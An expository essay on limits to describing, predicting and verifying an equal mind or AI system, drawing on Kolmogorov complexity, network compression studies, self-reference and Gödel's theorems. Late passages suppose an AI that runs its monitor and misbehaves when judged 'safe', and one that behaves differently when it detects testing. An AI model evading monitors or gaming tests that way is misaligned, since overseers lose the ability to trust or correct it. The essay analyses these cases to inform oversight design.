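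No method can compute the complexity of every string, though. The length of any program that outputs a string is an upper limit on the string's complexity. To find the exact value, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run for so long that we can't tell whether they will ever stop.

In the 1970s, Gregory Chaitin turned this difficulty into an incompleteness theorem. It applies to any set of axioms whose proofs a computer can check and which never proves anything false about complexity. For each such set, there is some number *c* such that nobody can prove from the axioms that any particular string has complexity greater than *c*.

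To see why, imagine a 20,000-bit program that goes through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity greater than a million bits, and then prints that string. If the search ever succeeded, a 20,000-bit program would have printed a string that was proved to have no program under a million bits. The proved statement would be false, which we assumed could not happen, so the search never succeeds. Yet almost every two-million-bit string does have a complexity greater than a million bits, by the counting argument.

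The size of *c* depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that lists everything that follows from the axioms. The 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the ZF axioms gives a rough idea of that length. Each of its roughly 1,500 instructions takes about 12 bits, so the whole machine takes about 18,000 bits, or a little over two kilobytes. A program that searches for proofs about complexity would be somewhat longer, but the limit for ordinary mathematics is probably still in the kilobytes. The weights of a language model fill gigabytes. So nobody reasoning from ZF could prove that a particular model has no description shorter than, say, a megabyte.

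This limit means that no one can prove a particular brain or network is too complex for a short description, and decades of failure to find one would not amount to a proof. Even someone who has found a short description cannot prove, beyond the same limit, that there isn't a much shorter one. The limit depends on the strength of the examiner's reasoning, not on the memory of the examiner or the subject. Adding new axioms raises it by little more than the number of bits it takes to state them.

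An examiner could get around the theorem in two ways, though neither is very satisfying. The examiner could ask only about programs that finish within a set number of steps and, in principle, try them all. Or the examiner could accept strong evidence instead of proof. Someone who has just tossed a million coins can be 99.9 per cent sure that the record of the results can't be compressed by more than ten bits, but that estimate relies on the tosses being random, so it doesn't carry over to a mind.

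According to Man Without Qualities' *but our brain can’t understand the picture* (2020), Hayek regarded the mind's inability to explain itself as a generalised case of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Chaitin's theorem connects incompleteness with complexity, but it doesn't support Hayek's view, because it rules out proving that a thing is complex and doesn't rule out explaining complex things.

### Programs that use their own text

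In *Ask LW*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant described a friend's argument that no physical system can fully understand itself, because it would have to use its own resources to do so. The participant had replied by imagining a second, larger brain that watches the first, then a third that watches the second, and so on. Someone else suggested a simpler reply, which was to ask whether the friend had ever written a program that prints its own text.

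It seems as though such a program would have to contain its text, which would have to contain the text again, without end. An instruction in English shows how to avoid this:

Write twice, the second time in quotation marks, the words: "Write twice, the second time in quotation marks, the words:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will write out all of it, including the quotation marks. It uses the same words twice, once as an order and once as text to copy. The instruction therefore contains a description of only half of itself, and the reader produces the other half by copying.

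Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick works for any task. If a program P accepts the text of some program together with another input, Kleene's *recursion theorem* guarantees a program R that does with each input exactly what P would do if it also had R's text. R stores the text of its second half as data. When it runs, it reconstructs the text of its first half from that data, joins the two and passes the result to P. For example, if P counts the words in a program, R counts the words in its own text.

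So a program can have a complete description of itself and use it. This doesn't contradict the counting proof, because the program's text is not the whole contents of the machine. R needs free memory to assemble its text and do its work, so it could not run if it filled every bit of the machine. A self-printing program also has a complete description of itself without having anything we would normally call understanding. The participant in *Ask LW* hinted at this distinction by asking what the friend thought the difference was between understanding something and being able to specify it fully.

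The same idea makes some peers very easy to describe. If an AI system has access to its own weights and the subject is an exact copy, then "the same as mine" is a complete description. For a near-copy, the system needs to store only the differences. Developers often adapt a model by training a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of additional weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. An examiner with the original weights would need only the adapter to describe the adapted model completely. Even a small adapter can hold a nontrivial amount of information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that an adapter for one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stored at least two bits of random data per adapter weight. Still, equality can make a full description easier to hold, contrary to the informal argument.

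### Notebooks and disks

As another participant in *Ask LW* pointed out, people work through hard problems with pen and paper. The counting proof limits how much an examiner can hold at one time, but an examiner with an external description only has to hold the part it is reading and a note of its place, which takes 40 bits for a description of a trillion bits.

An examiner that wants to run the subject, not just read about it, also needs a notebook it can write in to record the subject's changing state. With a big enough notebook, an examiner with a tiny working memory can follow a subject of any size, though it may take a very long time. The questioner's old PC could run Windows 8 this way, with a big enough disk and a program that imitates a newer computer. The storage argument therefore applies only to an examiner that has to keep the whole description inside itself.

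### Hayek's adding machine

Hayek also illustrated his thesis with an adding machine, arguing that the number of different sums it can perform is larger than any number it can display. An eight-digit machine can do 10¹⁶ different sums, one for each pair of entries, but displaying that number would take seventeen digits.

This is true, but the machine can still have a short description. Starting from the right, it adds the two digits in each column and any carry, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries 1 if the result is ten or more. It shows an error if there is a carry left after the eighth column. A table of everything that can happen in one column has only 200 entries. The machine repeats the same step for all eight columns, so someone who understands the rule doesn't need a list of 10¹⁶ sums.

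Hayek's count would matter for a machine that gave an unrelated answer to every sum, because no short rule would cover its answers and a description would have to list all 10¹⁶ of them. But the machine would also have to contain those answers in some form, so it would be enormous. A device's complete description need not be much longer than a list of its parts and their connections, however many things the device can do.

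### How far trained networks compress

Trained networks fall somewhere between the adder and the coin tosses, and several groups have tried to measure where.

Developers usually store each weight of a language model in 16 bits, using the bfloat16 format. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (roughly, how large the number is) and seven give its digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that the sign and digits look almost random, but the exponent carries only about 2.6 bits of information because most of the 256 possible exponents never occur. Storing the exponents more compactly shrinks a model to about 70 per cent of its size without changing any weight. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, in which about 11 or 12 of the 16 bits carry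 information.

They also built a system that runs a model in compressed form, unpacking small blocks of weights as the processor needs them. This is a practical counterexample to the storage argument. If a network exactly fills one computer's memory, an identical computer can store a complete and exact description of it with about a quarter of the memory free, and can also run it.

The saving has little to do with what the network has learned, though. According to *LCT* (2026), the exponents of random numbers drawn from a bell curve contain 2.545 bits of information each, and those of real weights contain 2.58 to 2.70. Most of the waste therefore comes from the number format. The figure that Tan and colleagues describe as the minimum for any lossless encoding is a minimum only for methods that encode each weight separately. The output of a random number generator would look just as incompressible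 by their measure, even though a short program and a starting number can reproduce all of it.

Another approach is to measure how much a network can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of small and medium-sized models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured how many bits each model saved when used to compress those strings. As they added more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not increase how much the models could memorise.

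Random strings cannot be compressed, so any bits a model saves in encoding them must be stored in the model. Morris and colleagues' result therefore also gives a lower bound. A network full of random data almost certainly has no description much shorter than 3.5 bits per weight. The bound varies with the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 for small networks memorising random labels. These figures are not lower bounds for a network trained on ordinary text, which may not have filled its capacity and whose contents are not random.

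The shortest descriptions of such networks so far describe their training. A sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training code. The sender transmits the training data piece by piece, and the receiver trains on each piece as it arrives. The receiver ends up with the finished network without being sent any weights, as Yang, Shi and colleagues point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026). But the message has to specify all the data, including details that the network never learns. In *Requential Coding* (2026), Qiu, Finzi and colleagues tried this on networks with 100 million weights, and the message was longer than the weights at 32 bits each.

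One remedy is to subtract the part of the message that is about the data and count only the remainder as the network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this estimate but says it isn't rigorous. Yang and colleagues have since proved that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the remainder is on average at least as large as the network's description length, in a sense that depends on the training method.

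Qiu and colleagues found a better remedy, which gives a real code instead of an estimate. The network they want to describe, the student, generates candidate texts for its own training, and a second network, the teacher, picks one. The receiver can generate the same candidates from the same random seed, so the sender only has to transmit the number of the chosen text, which takes very few bits if the student already agrees with the teacher. For models trained on the usual 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight, the whole message took about one bit per weight. Larger networks had shorter descriptions than smaller ones that predicted text equally well.

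The message describes the student exactly, but the student only approximates the teacher. Finding the right candidates could also take impossibly long, so Qiu and colleagues calculated the message's length without sending it. Even so, their result suggests that typical language models are far more compressible than a sequence of coin tosses. There is some evidence that models become less compressible as they learn. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, rounding the weights more and more coarsely until the predictions got worse by a set amount. Versions from later in training could be rounded less before reaching that point.

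At one bit per weight, a description of a model with eight billion weights takes up a gigabyte. That easily fits inside a computer of equal capacity, but it is as long as half a million pages of plain text, and no person would learn anything by reading it.

### Describing the training instead of the weights

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, the neuroscientists Lillicrap and Kording (2019) proposed giving up on short descriptions of trained networks. They noted that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights that nobody can interpret. They recommended describing the network's architecture, objective and learning rule instead. They wanted neuroscientists to do the same for the brain, and to ask how it learns to work instead of how it works. Human DNA has at most about six billion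 bits, so whatever evolution put into the brain must fit into 750 megabytes.

They compared noughts and crosses with Go. Three rules make a player unbeatable at noughts and crosses, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a short list of rules for judging a position in Go. They expected a system with the broad abilities of a person to be even harder to compress than one that only plays Go or only recognises images, because so much human knowledge is about arbitrary details. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, which nobody could work out from a general principle.

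Perfect play in Go has a short description: try every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose the best. Following it would take longer than the universe will last. As far as anyone knows, no description of perfect play is both short and quick to use, and Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of speed. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Its code, the rules of Go and the random numbers used in training are in principle a complete description of its millions of weights. If the random numbers come from a short seed, that description is tiny, but it doesn't explain why the program chooses one move over another.

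For networks that learn from data, a description that includes the data isn't even short. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether we are "doomed to carry around the full ImageNet dataset" (a large collection of labelled photographs) as part of our description of vision. The problem is worse for language models. Morris and colleagues mention a model of about 32 gigabytes that learned from about seven terabytes of text, so a description that included the text would be some 200 times as long as the weights.

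Lillicrap and Kording's kind of understanding is useful to engineers, who can change the learning rule and predict roughly what will happen. It is less useful to overseers, because the same code can produce a harmless model from one set of data and a dangerous model from another, and overseers cannot tell the two apart from the learning rule alone.

### Leaving out the detail

Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual atoms. A participant in *Ask LW* thought this description shows more understanding than a complete simulation would. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a similar description would work for brains. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of events since birth.

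The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, gives a more general reason for doubt, which he calls *computational irreducibility*. In many systems, he argues, the only general way to find out what will happen is to follow the rules step by step. His favourite examples are *cellular automata*. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives a result for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some quickly produce patterns that look random, and rule 110 can carry out any computation.

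Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether this rules out predictions that leave out detail. They divided the row into blocks of cells, replaced each block with a single symbol, and looked for a new rule that would correctly update the symbols without using the original cells. Running the original rule and then simplifying had to give exactly the same result as simplifying first and then running the new rule.

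Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. They did not know whether those rules cannot be simplified or whether a search with larger blocks would have worked.

Rule 146 is a good example of what they gained. Its patterns look random, and changing a few starting cells can cause differences that spread without limit. But if we group the cells in threes and call a group black only when all three cells are black, the groups follow rule 128, under which a group stays black only if both its neighbours are also black. Every black region loses one group at each end per step, so we can tell from its width when it will vanish, although the small-scale pattern remains as hard to predict as before.

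Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so some questions about its future are undecidable. Israeli and Goldenfeld nevertheless reduced it to a rule under which everything turns white at once. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they tracked only the sequence white, black, white, black, white, which rule 110 can never produce. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they accept that this case is trivial and offer a better one. They reduced a 14-state automaton, also capable of any computation, to four states that never change. This reduction shows which structures persist, though they had to choose some entries in the automaton's rule table themselves.

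Even the trivial case gives a general result about a universal computer. Checking the 128 rows of seven cells that could come before the sequence is enough to confirm that it never appears after the start. If that sequence were the dangerous behaviour, an overseer would need no other check.

Wolfram agrees that irreducible systems contain "pockets of reducibility", and he thinks brains rely on finding them. He suggests that a bigger brain could hold more of them in mind at once. He also observes that human languages have about 30,000 common words, while neural networks may form millions of concepts, most of them unnamed. If so, an examiner's capacity could affect how good its working explanation is, even when it has enough capacity to form one.

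Cellular automata may be unusually easy to simplify, because every cell obeys the same short rule. Using blocks of two cells and two symbols, Israeli and Goldenfeld could simplify about a third of the 256 rules. With randomly chosen four-state rules, they succeeded about once in 16 million attempts. A trained network has billions of different weights learned from irregular data, so it might behave more like the random rules. But its weights are not random either, and only studies of real networks can show how much detail an examiner can safely ignore.

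## Proofs that no system can predict itself or a peer on every question

An examiner with a complete description of a subject still has to work out what the subject will do, and the subject may defy the prediction. If you tell a contrary child that she will pick the red cup, she picks the blue one. Philosophers began basing arguments on this kind of defiance in the 1950s, and physicists later turned some of them into theorems. The arguments all concern exact prediction.

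### Predictions that people can defy

In 1950 Karl Popper argued that no predicting machine could answer every question about its own future, even in a world of purely classical mechanics. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) credits Popper with the idea that paradoxes like Gödel's can prevent a system from predicting its own behaviour.

The brain researcher Donald MacKay gave a more concrete argument in 1960. Suppose a scientist derives from a complete account of your brain that you will order soup. If you read the account and believe it, your brain changes, and the account no longer describes it. The scientist could instead describe your brain as it will be once you believe the account. But that version is true only if you believe it, so you would make no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that your choice is open from your own point of view, even if an onlooker who keeps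 quiet can predict it. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, report that MacKay denied his argument had any connection with the work of Gödel or Turing.

A prediction can sometimes account for its own effect on the outcome. Suppose that 900 people would visit a beach if they saw no forecast, and that one of them stays away for every two visitors forecast. A forecast of 900 would bring only 450 people, but a forecast of 600 would keep 300 away and be correct. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, rejects an earlier informal claim that predictions can never do this, because the claim conflicts with well-established results in control engineering.

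The trick fails when someone has only two options and is determined to take the one that wasn't forecast. Nayakar and Srikanth model such a person as a program that receives the predictor's output about itself and returns the opposite. A short, ordinary program can contradict any forecast it receives in time, so their conclusion that free will must come from something "extra-physical" doesn't follow.

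Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that a predictor can fail even if it keeps its forecast secret. He described a chooser who wants above all to be unpredictable, and who has the same data, scientific laws and calculating ability as her predictor. She can work out the secret forecast herself and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that nobody could predict her, even if her behaviour followed strict laws.

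A year later, David Lewis and Jane Richardson pointed out that Scriven had wrongly assumed that both people could have enough time to finish their reasoning. The predictor has to follow the chooser's reasoning to its end. Her reasoning includes a reconstruction of his, so he needs more time than she takes. But to reconstruct his reasoning, she needs more time than he takes. For any given chooser there may be a predictor with enough time, and vice versa, but there is no pair in which both have enough.

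Scriven's chooser can therefore be sure of escaping prediction only if she has more computing time than her predictor. If they have the same amount, neither can finish by retracing the other's steps, so equal capacity matters here in the sense of equal computing time. But one of them might still predict the other by finding a shortcut, and Lewis and Richardson did not have to settle when shortcuts exist.

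### Lloyd's theorems about deciders

Lloyd replaced the people with programs. A *decider* takes a yes-or-no question and answers "yes", answers "no" or runs forever. No single program can predict which of the three will happen for every decider and every question, because it could then solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Lloyd infers that some decisions will always be unpredictable and that there is no general way to tell in advance which ones. Allowing the predictor to make mistakes changes the result only a little, because any given algorithm must still fail on some share of cases. Better algorithms can make that share smaller and smaller.

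Real deciders have deadlines. Lloyd's example is a dog that must either flee or fight, and that will have to fight if it hasn't decided to flee in time. So he also considers deciders whose silence at a deadline counts as "no". Predicting these is possible in principle, since a predictor can run the decider until the deadline and see what it does. The open question is whether a predictor can always be quicker than that. Lloyd's proof that it can't goes as follows:

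1. Number all the deciders, and number all the questions. Draw up an endless table with a row for each decider and a column for each question. Each cell holds the answer that the decider gives by the deadline, which may be later for longer programs and questions.
2. Suppose that some predictor, F, can work out any cell of the table within the deadline.
3. Use F to build a decider, G. When G receives question number *k*, it uses F to find out how decider number *k* answers that question, and then gives the opposite answer.
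4. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so G also meets the deadline. It therefore has its own row in the table. Call its number *g*.
5. When G receives question number *g*, it must give the opposite of its own answer. This is impossible, so F must sometimes miss the deadline.

The method comes from a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who used it to prove what is now called the *time hierarchy theorem*. The theorem shows that computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. For example, the problem that G was supposed to solve can't be solved by the deadline T, but Hartmanis and Stearns showed that time proportional to T² is enough.

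Lloyd proves that a general predictor must *sometimes* take longer than the decider. His proof shows this for G, which contains the predictor. Elsewhere in the paper he makes a stronger claim, that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must put in at least as much effort as we do "on average". The proof doesn't support this, because an average depends on which decisions come up and how often, and Lloyd doesn't specify either. There are also easy exceptions, such as a program that counts to a billion and then answers "no". Anyone who reads the program's text can predict its answer long before the count is over.

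Lloyd gives a better exception. For years he and his wife went to lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He studied the menu at length each time and always ordered the same half portion of chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that he could order anything. His wife knew all along what he would order, presumably with less effort than he spent choosing.

The same caution applies to his remark that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself. This holds for a system that must answer every question about its own future decisions, but some decisions can be predicted without deliberating. For example, a man who has eaten porridge every morning for twenty years can predict tomorrow's breakfast that way.

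Lloyd mainly wanted to explain why people feel free, and his explanation requires only that they cannot foresee all their own decisions. He accepts that an outsider may predict those decisions better. He writes that a decision can remain open to the person making it even if a neuroscientist monitoring her brain correctly predicts it before she knows what it will be.

### Wolpert's theorem as a game of matching pennies

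Wolpert's proofs, which don't rely on programs or deadlines, start with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* is anything that has a *setup* and a *conclusion* in each of these histories. The setup includes the question the device has to answer and any data or software given to it. The conclusion is "yes" or "no". Both a computer that forecasts the weather and a person with a telescope fit this definition.

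A device can *infer* a quantity if, for every value the quantity might have, some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" The answer must be correct in every possible history in which the device has that setup. Inferring a future quantity means predicting it exactly, but the definition also covers observing the present and remembering the past.

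No device can infer its own conclusion. If it is asked "Will you answer this question with 'no'?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong answers. Wolpert applies this result to an intellect that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in the early nineteenth century, which knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. Such an intellect would get at least one question wrong, even if it had more computing power or the right answer stored in its memory. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, adds that a team of intellects covering for one another would also fail, because the whole team would count as one device with a conclusion of its own.

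This limits only what a device can report as its conclusion. A woman who cannot answer a question correctly aloud may still be able to write the correct answer on a piece of paper. If someone then asks what she is going to write, she needs a second piece of paper. Every way of answering fails on some question, but it is always an odd question about the answer given in that way.

Wolpert proves that no two *distinguishable* devices can both infer each other's conclusions. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

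The proof is a game of matching pennies. In that game Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Now let "yes" be heads and "no" be tails, and suppose that Alice and Bob can each infer the other's conclusion:

1. Some setup guarantees that Alice correctly answers the question "Will Bob say yes?" With that setup, her answer always matches his.
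2. Some setup guarantees that Bob correctly answers the question "Will Alice say no?" With that setup, his answer always differs from hers.
3. Alice and Bob are distinguishable, so there is a possible history in which both have these setups.
4. In that history their answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

The contradiction depends on asking Alice and Bob opposite questions. If both are asked "Will the other say yes?", they can both answer "yes" and be right. If both are asked "Will the other say no?", one can answer "yes" and the other "no", and both are right. But if each is asked a different one of these questions, exactly one of them must be wrong. Distinguishability matters because it ensures that this combination can occur. If some law of nature meant that Alice and Bob always got the same kind of question, they could predict each other perfectly.

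The theorem does not depend on size, speed or strength of reasoning, so although Alice and Bob can reasonably be called peers, the result does not require them to be equal. It applies to two thermostats, and it would apply to two machines that could solve the halting problem.

The theorem still allows prediction in one direction. Among any number of mutually distinguishable devices, one may be able to predict all the others, but no more than one can. Wolpert calls a version of this, "somewhat tongue in cheek", a monotheism theorem. Three devices can also predict one another in a ring, where A predicts B, B predicts C and C predicts A, provided that some combination of the three devices' setups never occurs. Wolpert also constructs two devices that are exact copies, each with only two setups, and shows that one can infer the other. A device can therefore predict its equal on every question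 as long as the equal can't do the same in return.

Equality does matter for a more demanding kind of prediction, which Wolpert calls *strong inference*. The examiner must be able to put the subject into any setup and correctly infer the subject's conclusion each time. No two devices can do this to each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. No device with a finite number of setups can do it to a copy of itself either, because it would need twice as many setups as it has. Suppose the subject has eight setups. For each one, the examiner needs one setup for the question "Is the conclusion yes?" and another for "Is the conclusion no?", which makes sixteen, but a copy of the subject has only eight.

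This is close to what people usually mean by saying that no mind can fully understand its equal, if capacity is measured by the number of possible setups. But one extra bit of memory doubles that number, and may be all that separates a peer from an examiner that could pass this test.

### Predictions that only have to be good

Overseers seldom need perfect devices, so it also matters what happens when devices are sometimes wrong. Wolpert scores a device +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. He defines the device's *accuracy* as its expected score under the best setup for each question, averaged over all possible questions. A device that is always right has an accuracy of 1, and one that tosses a coin has an accuracy of 0.

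His bound applies to two devices with two setups each, where the setup of one is statistically independent of the setup of the other. Let α be the probability that the first device is in the first of its setups, and let β be the same probability for the second device. If they infer each other with accuracies ε₁ and ε₂, then

ε₁ε₂ ≤ max |αβ*k*² + α*km* + β*kn* + *mn*|,

where *k* = *z*₁ + *z*₄ − *z*₂ − *z*₃, *m* = *z*₂ − *z*₄ and *n* = *z*₃ − *z*₄. The maximum is over all the ways of making each of the four *z*'s either 0 or 1. There is one *z* for each combination of the two setups, and it records whether the devices then give the same answer (1) or different answers (0).

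If each device spends half its time in each setup, the right-hand side is ¼. Both devices can then have an accuracy of ½, which means giving the right answer three times out of four. For example, each could always be right on one question and do no better than chance on the other.

The bound is much looser when one setup is more likely than the other. If Alice and Bob each face "Will the other say yes?" nine times out of ten and the reverse question once in ten, the formula allows the product of their accuracies to reach 0.81. They can reach this limit, with an accuracy of 0.9 each, by giving matching answers when both have the more common question and different answers otherwise. As the reverse question becomes rarer, both accuracies can get closer to 1.

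In his 2017 paper, Wolpert proves a similar result for devices with correlated setups. Two distinguishable devices can infer each other with accuracies as close to 1 as you like, because distinguishability requires only that every combination of setups be possible, even if some are extremely rare. Wolpert thinks that independence restores "strong restrictions" on mutual prediction, but his formula shows that it does so only when the combinations that cause errors come up fairly often.

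For oversight, then, much depends on who picks the questions. Two systems answering ordinary questions about each other might rarely encounter the case in which one has to be wrong. But a system trying to thwart the other will look for that case and produce it as often as it can.

### More computing time and a sealed envelope

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, thinks that arguments from self-reference don't address what people find troubling about prediction. Bob's freedom seems more at risk if Alice can predict him than if he can predict himself, and these arguments don't rule out Alice predicting Bob if she has slightly more computing power than he does.

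Aaronson bases this on how little the time hierarchy theorem rules out. A single program can simulate every program that needs at most *n*² steps for an input of length *n*, and it can do so in *n* to the power of 2.0001 steps. The theorem rules out simulating them all in significantly fewer than *n*² steps, but little else. These step counts describe very long inputs and ignore constant factors, so on a real machine a simulator may well run several times slower than the program it simulates. That is still far less work than running a finite machine through all its possible states.

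Alice also has to keep her prediction from Bob. Aaronson suggests that she seal it in an envelope for Bob to open after he has acted. Or she could send him a *cryptographic commitment*, an encrypted message that she can't change after sending and that he can't read until she releases the key. Aaronson thinks that if her predictions were reliably right, Bob's idea of himself would change as much as if he had seen them beforehand.

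Scriven's chooser could work out a prediction sealed in an envelope, but only by reproducing the calculation behind it, which takes more time than the predictor used. Alice's prediction is therefore safe if she keeps it secret and has a lead in computing time.

Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, show in detail what happens when a predictor has neither. They designed an experiment in which a predictor must produce its forecast by a fixed deadline. In the simplest version, a single photon passes through an optical device that can steer it to either of two detectors. Kleene's recursion theorem makes it possible for the device's controller to have a full description of the experiment, including the controller. The controller runs the predictor on that description and then adjusts the device to send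 the photon to the detector that was not predicted, so the predictor is always wrong.

As Wani and colleagues say, the logic is elementary and not specifically quantum. A light bulb and a switch would work as well as a photon. Their useful contribution is to state exactly what the argument requires. The experiment must be able to run the predictor on its own description, and the forecast must be able to influence the outcome during the same run. If engineers block that route, the argument no longer applies. They can still record the description, audit it, or use the forecast to set up later runs. Wani and colleagues call a design that blocks the route "Gödel-safe" and accept that it limits what the controller can do.

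An AI system that could run its own monitor before acting would be in the same position as the controller. Suppose it misbehaves exactly when the monitor's verdict is "safe". The monitor will be wrong about this system, but the monitor's designers can choose the kind of error. A verdict of "safe" misses the misbehavior, while a verdict of "unsafe" is only a false alarm, because the system then behaves. Engineers who verify software make the same choice between missed faults and false alarms.

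*Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (Altman, 2026) presents a theorem that must be false. It concerns an endless series of programs, each of which halts on every string in its own finite set. The theorem states that no general method can predict a certain collection of strings that depends on each program's answers, but a predictor could run each program on every string in its set and read off the collection. Altman also uses the theorem to derive P ≠ NP, the statement that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check, so that proof fails too.

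### Prediction by running a copy

Aaronson thinks the serious obstacle to predicting Bob is physical, since Alice has to learn enough about the state of his brain without destroying it. Quantum mechanics forbids making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, but Aaronson considers it an open scientific question whether this or anything similar prevents an outsider from predicting a brain.

Imperfect measurements could limit prediction even without quantum mechanics. In a chaotic system, small errors about the starting state grow exponentially. If the error doubles every second, measuring the start a thousand times more accurately extends good prediction by only about ten seconds. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines this standard fact with Gödel's theorems and claims that no agent can work out, for every chaotic system, how far ahead its own predictions will hold.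 The argument is only a loose sketch and doesn't establish this. But the exponential growth of errors is enough on its own to make brains hard to predict from measurements.

Neither difficulty arises for an AI system on a digital computer. Its state is a string of bits, which its overseers can copy exactly. They can then predict its output by running the copy, just as a child can predict one pocket calculator by pressing the same keys on another. The copy will give the same output if it has the same weights, code and memory, and receives the same input and random numbers. In practice it must also do its arithmetic in the same order, because tiny rounding differences can change one word of a reply and then everything after it.

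Overseers have further advantages that nobody has over a person. They can reset the copy and run it again with a different input, or run a thousand copies at once. They can also pause the original while they work, so a predictor no faster than its subject can finish first. Scriven's chooser and her predictor competed for time, but a paused system can't use that time to work out what its overseers will conclude.

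A copy can predict the original's response only to inputs that the overseers can supply in advance. If the system answers one question at a time, they can put each question to the copy first. But an agent that works for a week will read web pages and replies that haven't been written yet, so predicting its actions would require predicting those too. The overseers can invent plausible pages and replies, but the copy may then behave differently from the original, especially if it detects that it is being tested.

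Running a copy also predicts the original's behavior on only one input at a time. Each prediction is exact, but this method can't establish a general claim about all the inputs that nobody tries. It doesn't explain the behavior either. Someone who watches the copy refuse a request knows that the original will refuse it too, but may have no idea why.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, ask whether exact prediction could work in any other way. They imagine a cook, John Smith, who can make thousands of different breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night scientists scan him and his apartment in perfect detail and lock the data in a safe with a computer that calculates what he will make. Krumm and Müller argue that whether John is free depends on whether the calculation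 has to include something that corresponds to his memory of his wife, not on how fast the computer is.

They conjecture that any machine able to reproduce the output of every program must, for most programs, go through the program's own steps in some form, however long it takes. If that is right, exactly predicting a typical mind would require something very much like a copy of it, and any much shorter account would leave out some of the answers. Lloyd's wife is not a counterexample, because she predicted only one of her husband's habits.

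Krumm and Müller did not prove the conjecture, and they had trouble even stating it precisely. The universal machines in standard textbooks work step by step, but someone might design one that doesn't. The word "most" also allows exceptions, and which programs a machine can predict by a shortcut may depend on the machine. So even a proof would not show that a particular network has no shortcut, and an overseer who needs to predict only that network can still look for one.

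## What equal reasoners can prove and believe about each other

An examiner who cannot predict everything a peer will do may still want to establish that the peer reasons reliably in every conclusion it might reach. Equal capacity, in the sense of equal strength of reasoning, does limit this, because neither of two equally strong reasoners can prove that the other will never contradict itself.

### Why two theories cannot vouch for each other

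Logicians represent reasoners as *theories*. A theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, exact enough for a computer to check any proof. Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of whole numbers. ZF, a much stronger theory, also covers infinite sets. A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Consistency is a minimal requirement because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, true or false.

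In 1931, Gödel published his *second incompleteness theorem*: no consistent theory that contains a certain small amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) describes a theory that can prove its own consistency but is too weak to prove that every number has a next one.

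The theorem extends to pairs. Suppose that A and B are consistent theories with enough arithmetic, and that each proves the other's consistency.

1. B proves that A is consistent. This proof is a finite text that anyone can check step by step, so A proves that B has such a proof.
2. A contradiction derived in A would also be a finite text, and B could verify it. So A proves: "If A is inconsistent, B proves that A is inconsistent."
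3. Putting these together, A proves: "If A is inconsistent, B proves both that A is consistent and that it isn't, so B is inconsistent."
4. But A proves that B is consistent. Therefore A proves that A is consistent.
5. By Gödel's theorem, A must then be inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption.

Step 1 relies on the standard condition that if a theory proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) states this condition for a single theory. *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* (2022) quotes the logician Stephen Simpson's definition that one theory is stronger than another if it proves the other's consistency. By this definition, two consistent theories cannot each be stronger than the other.

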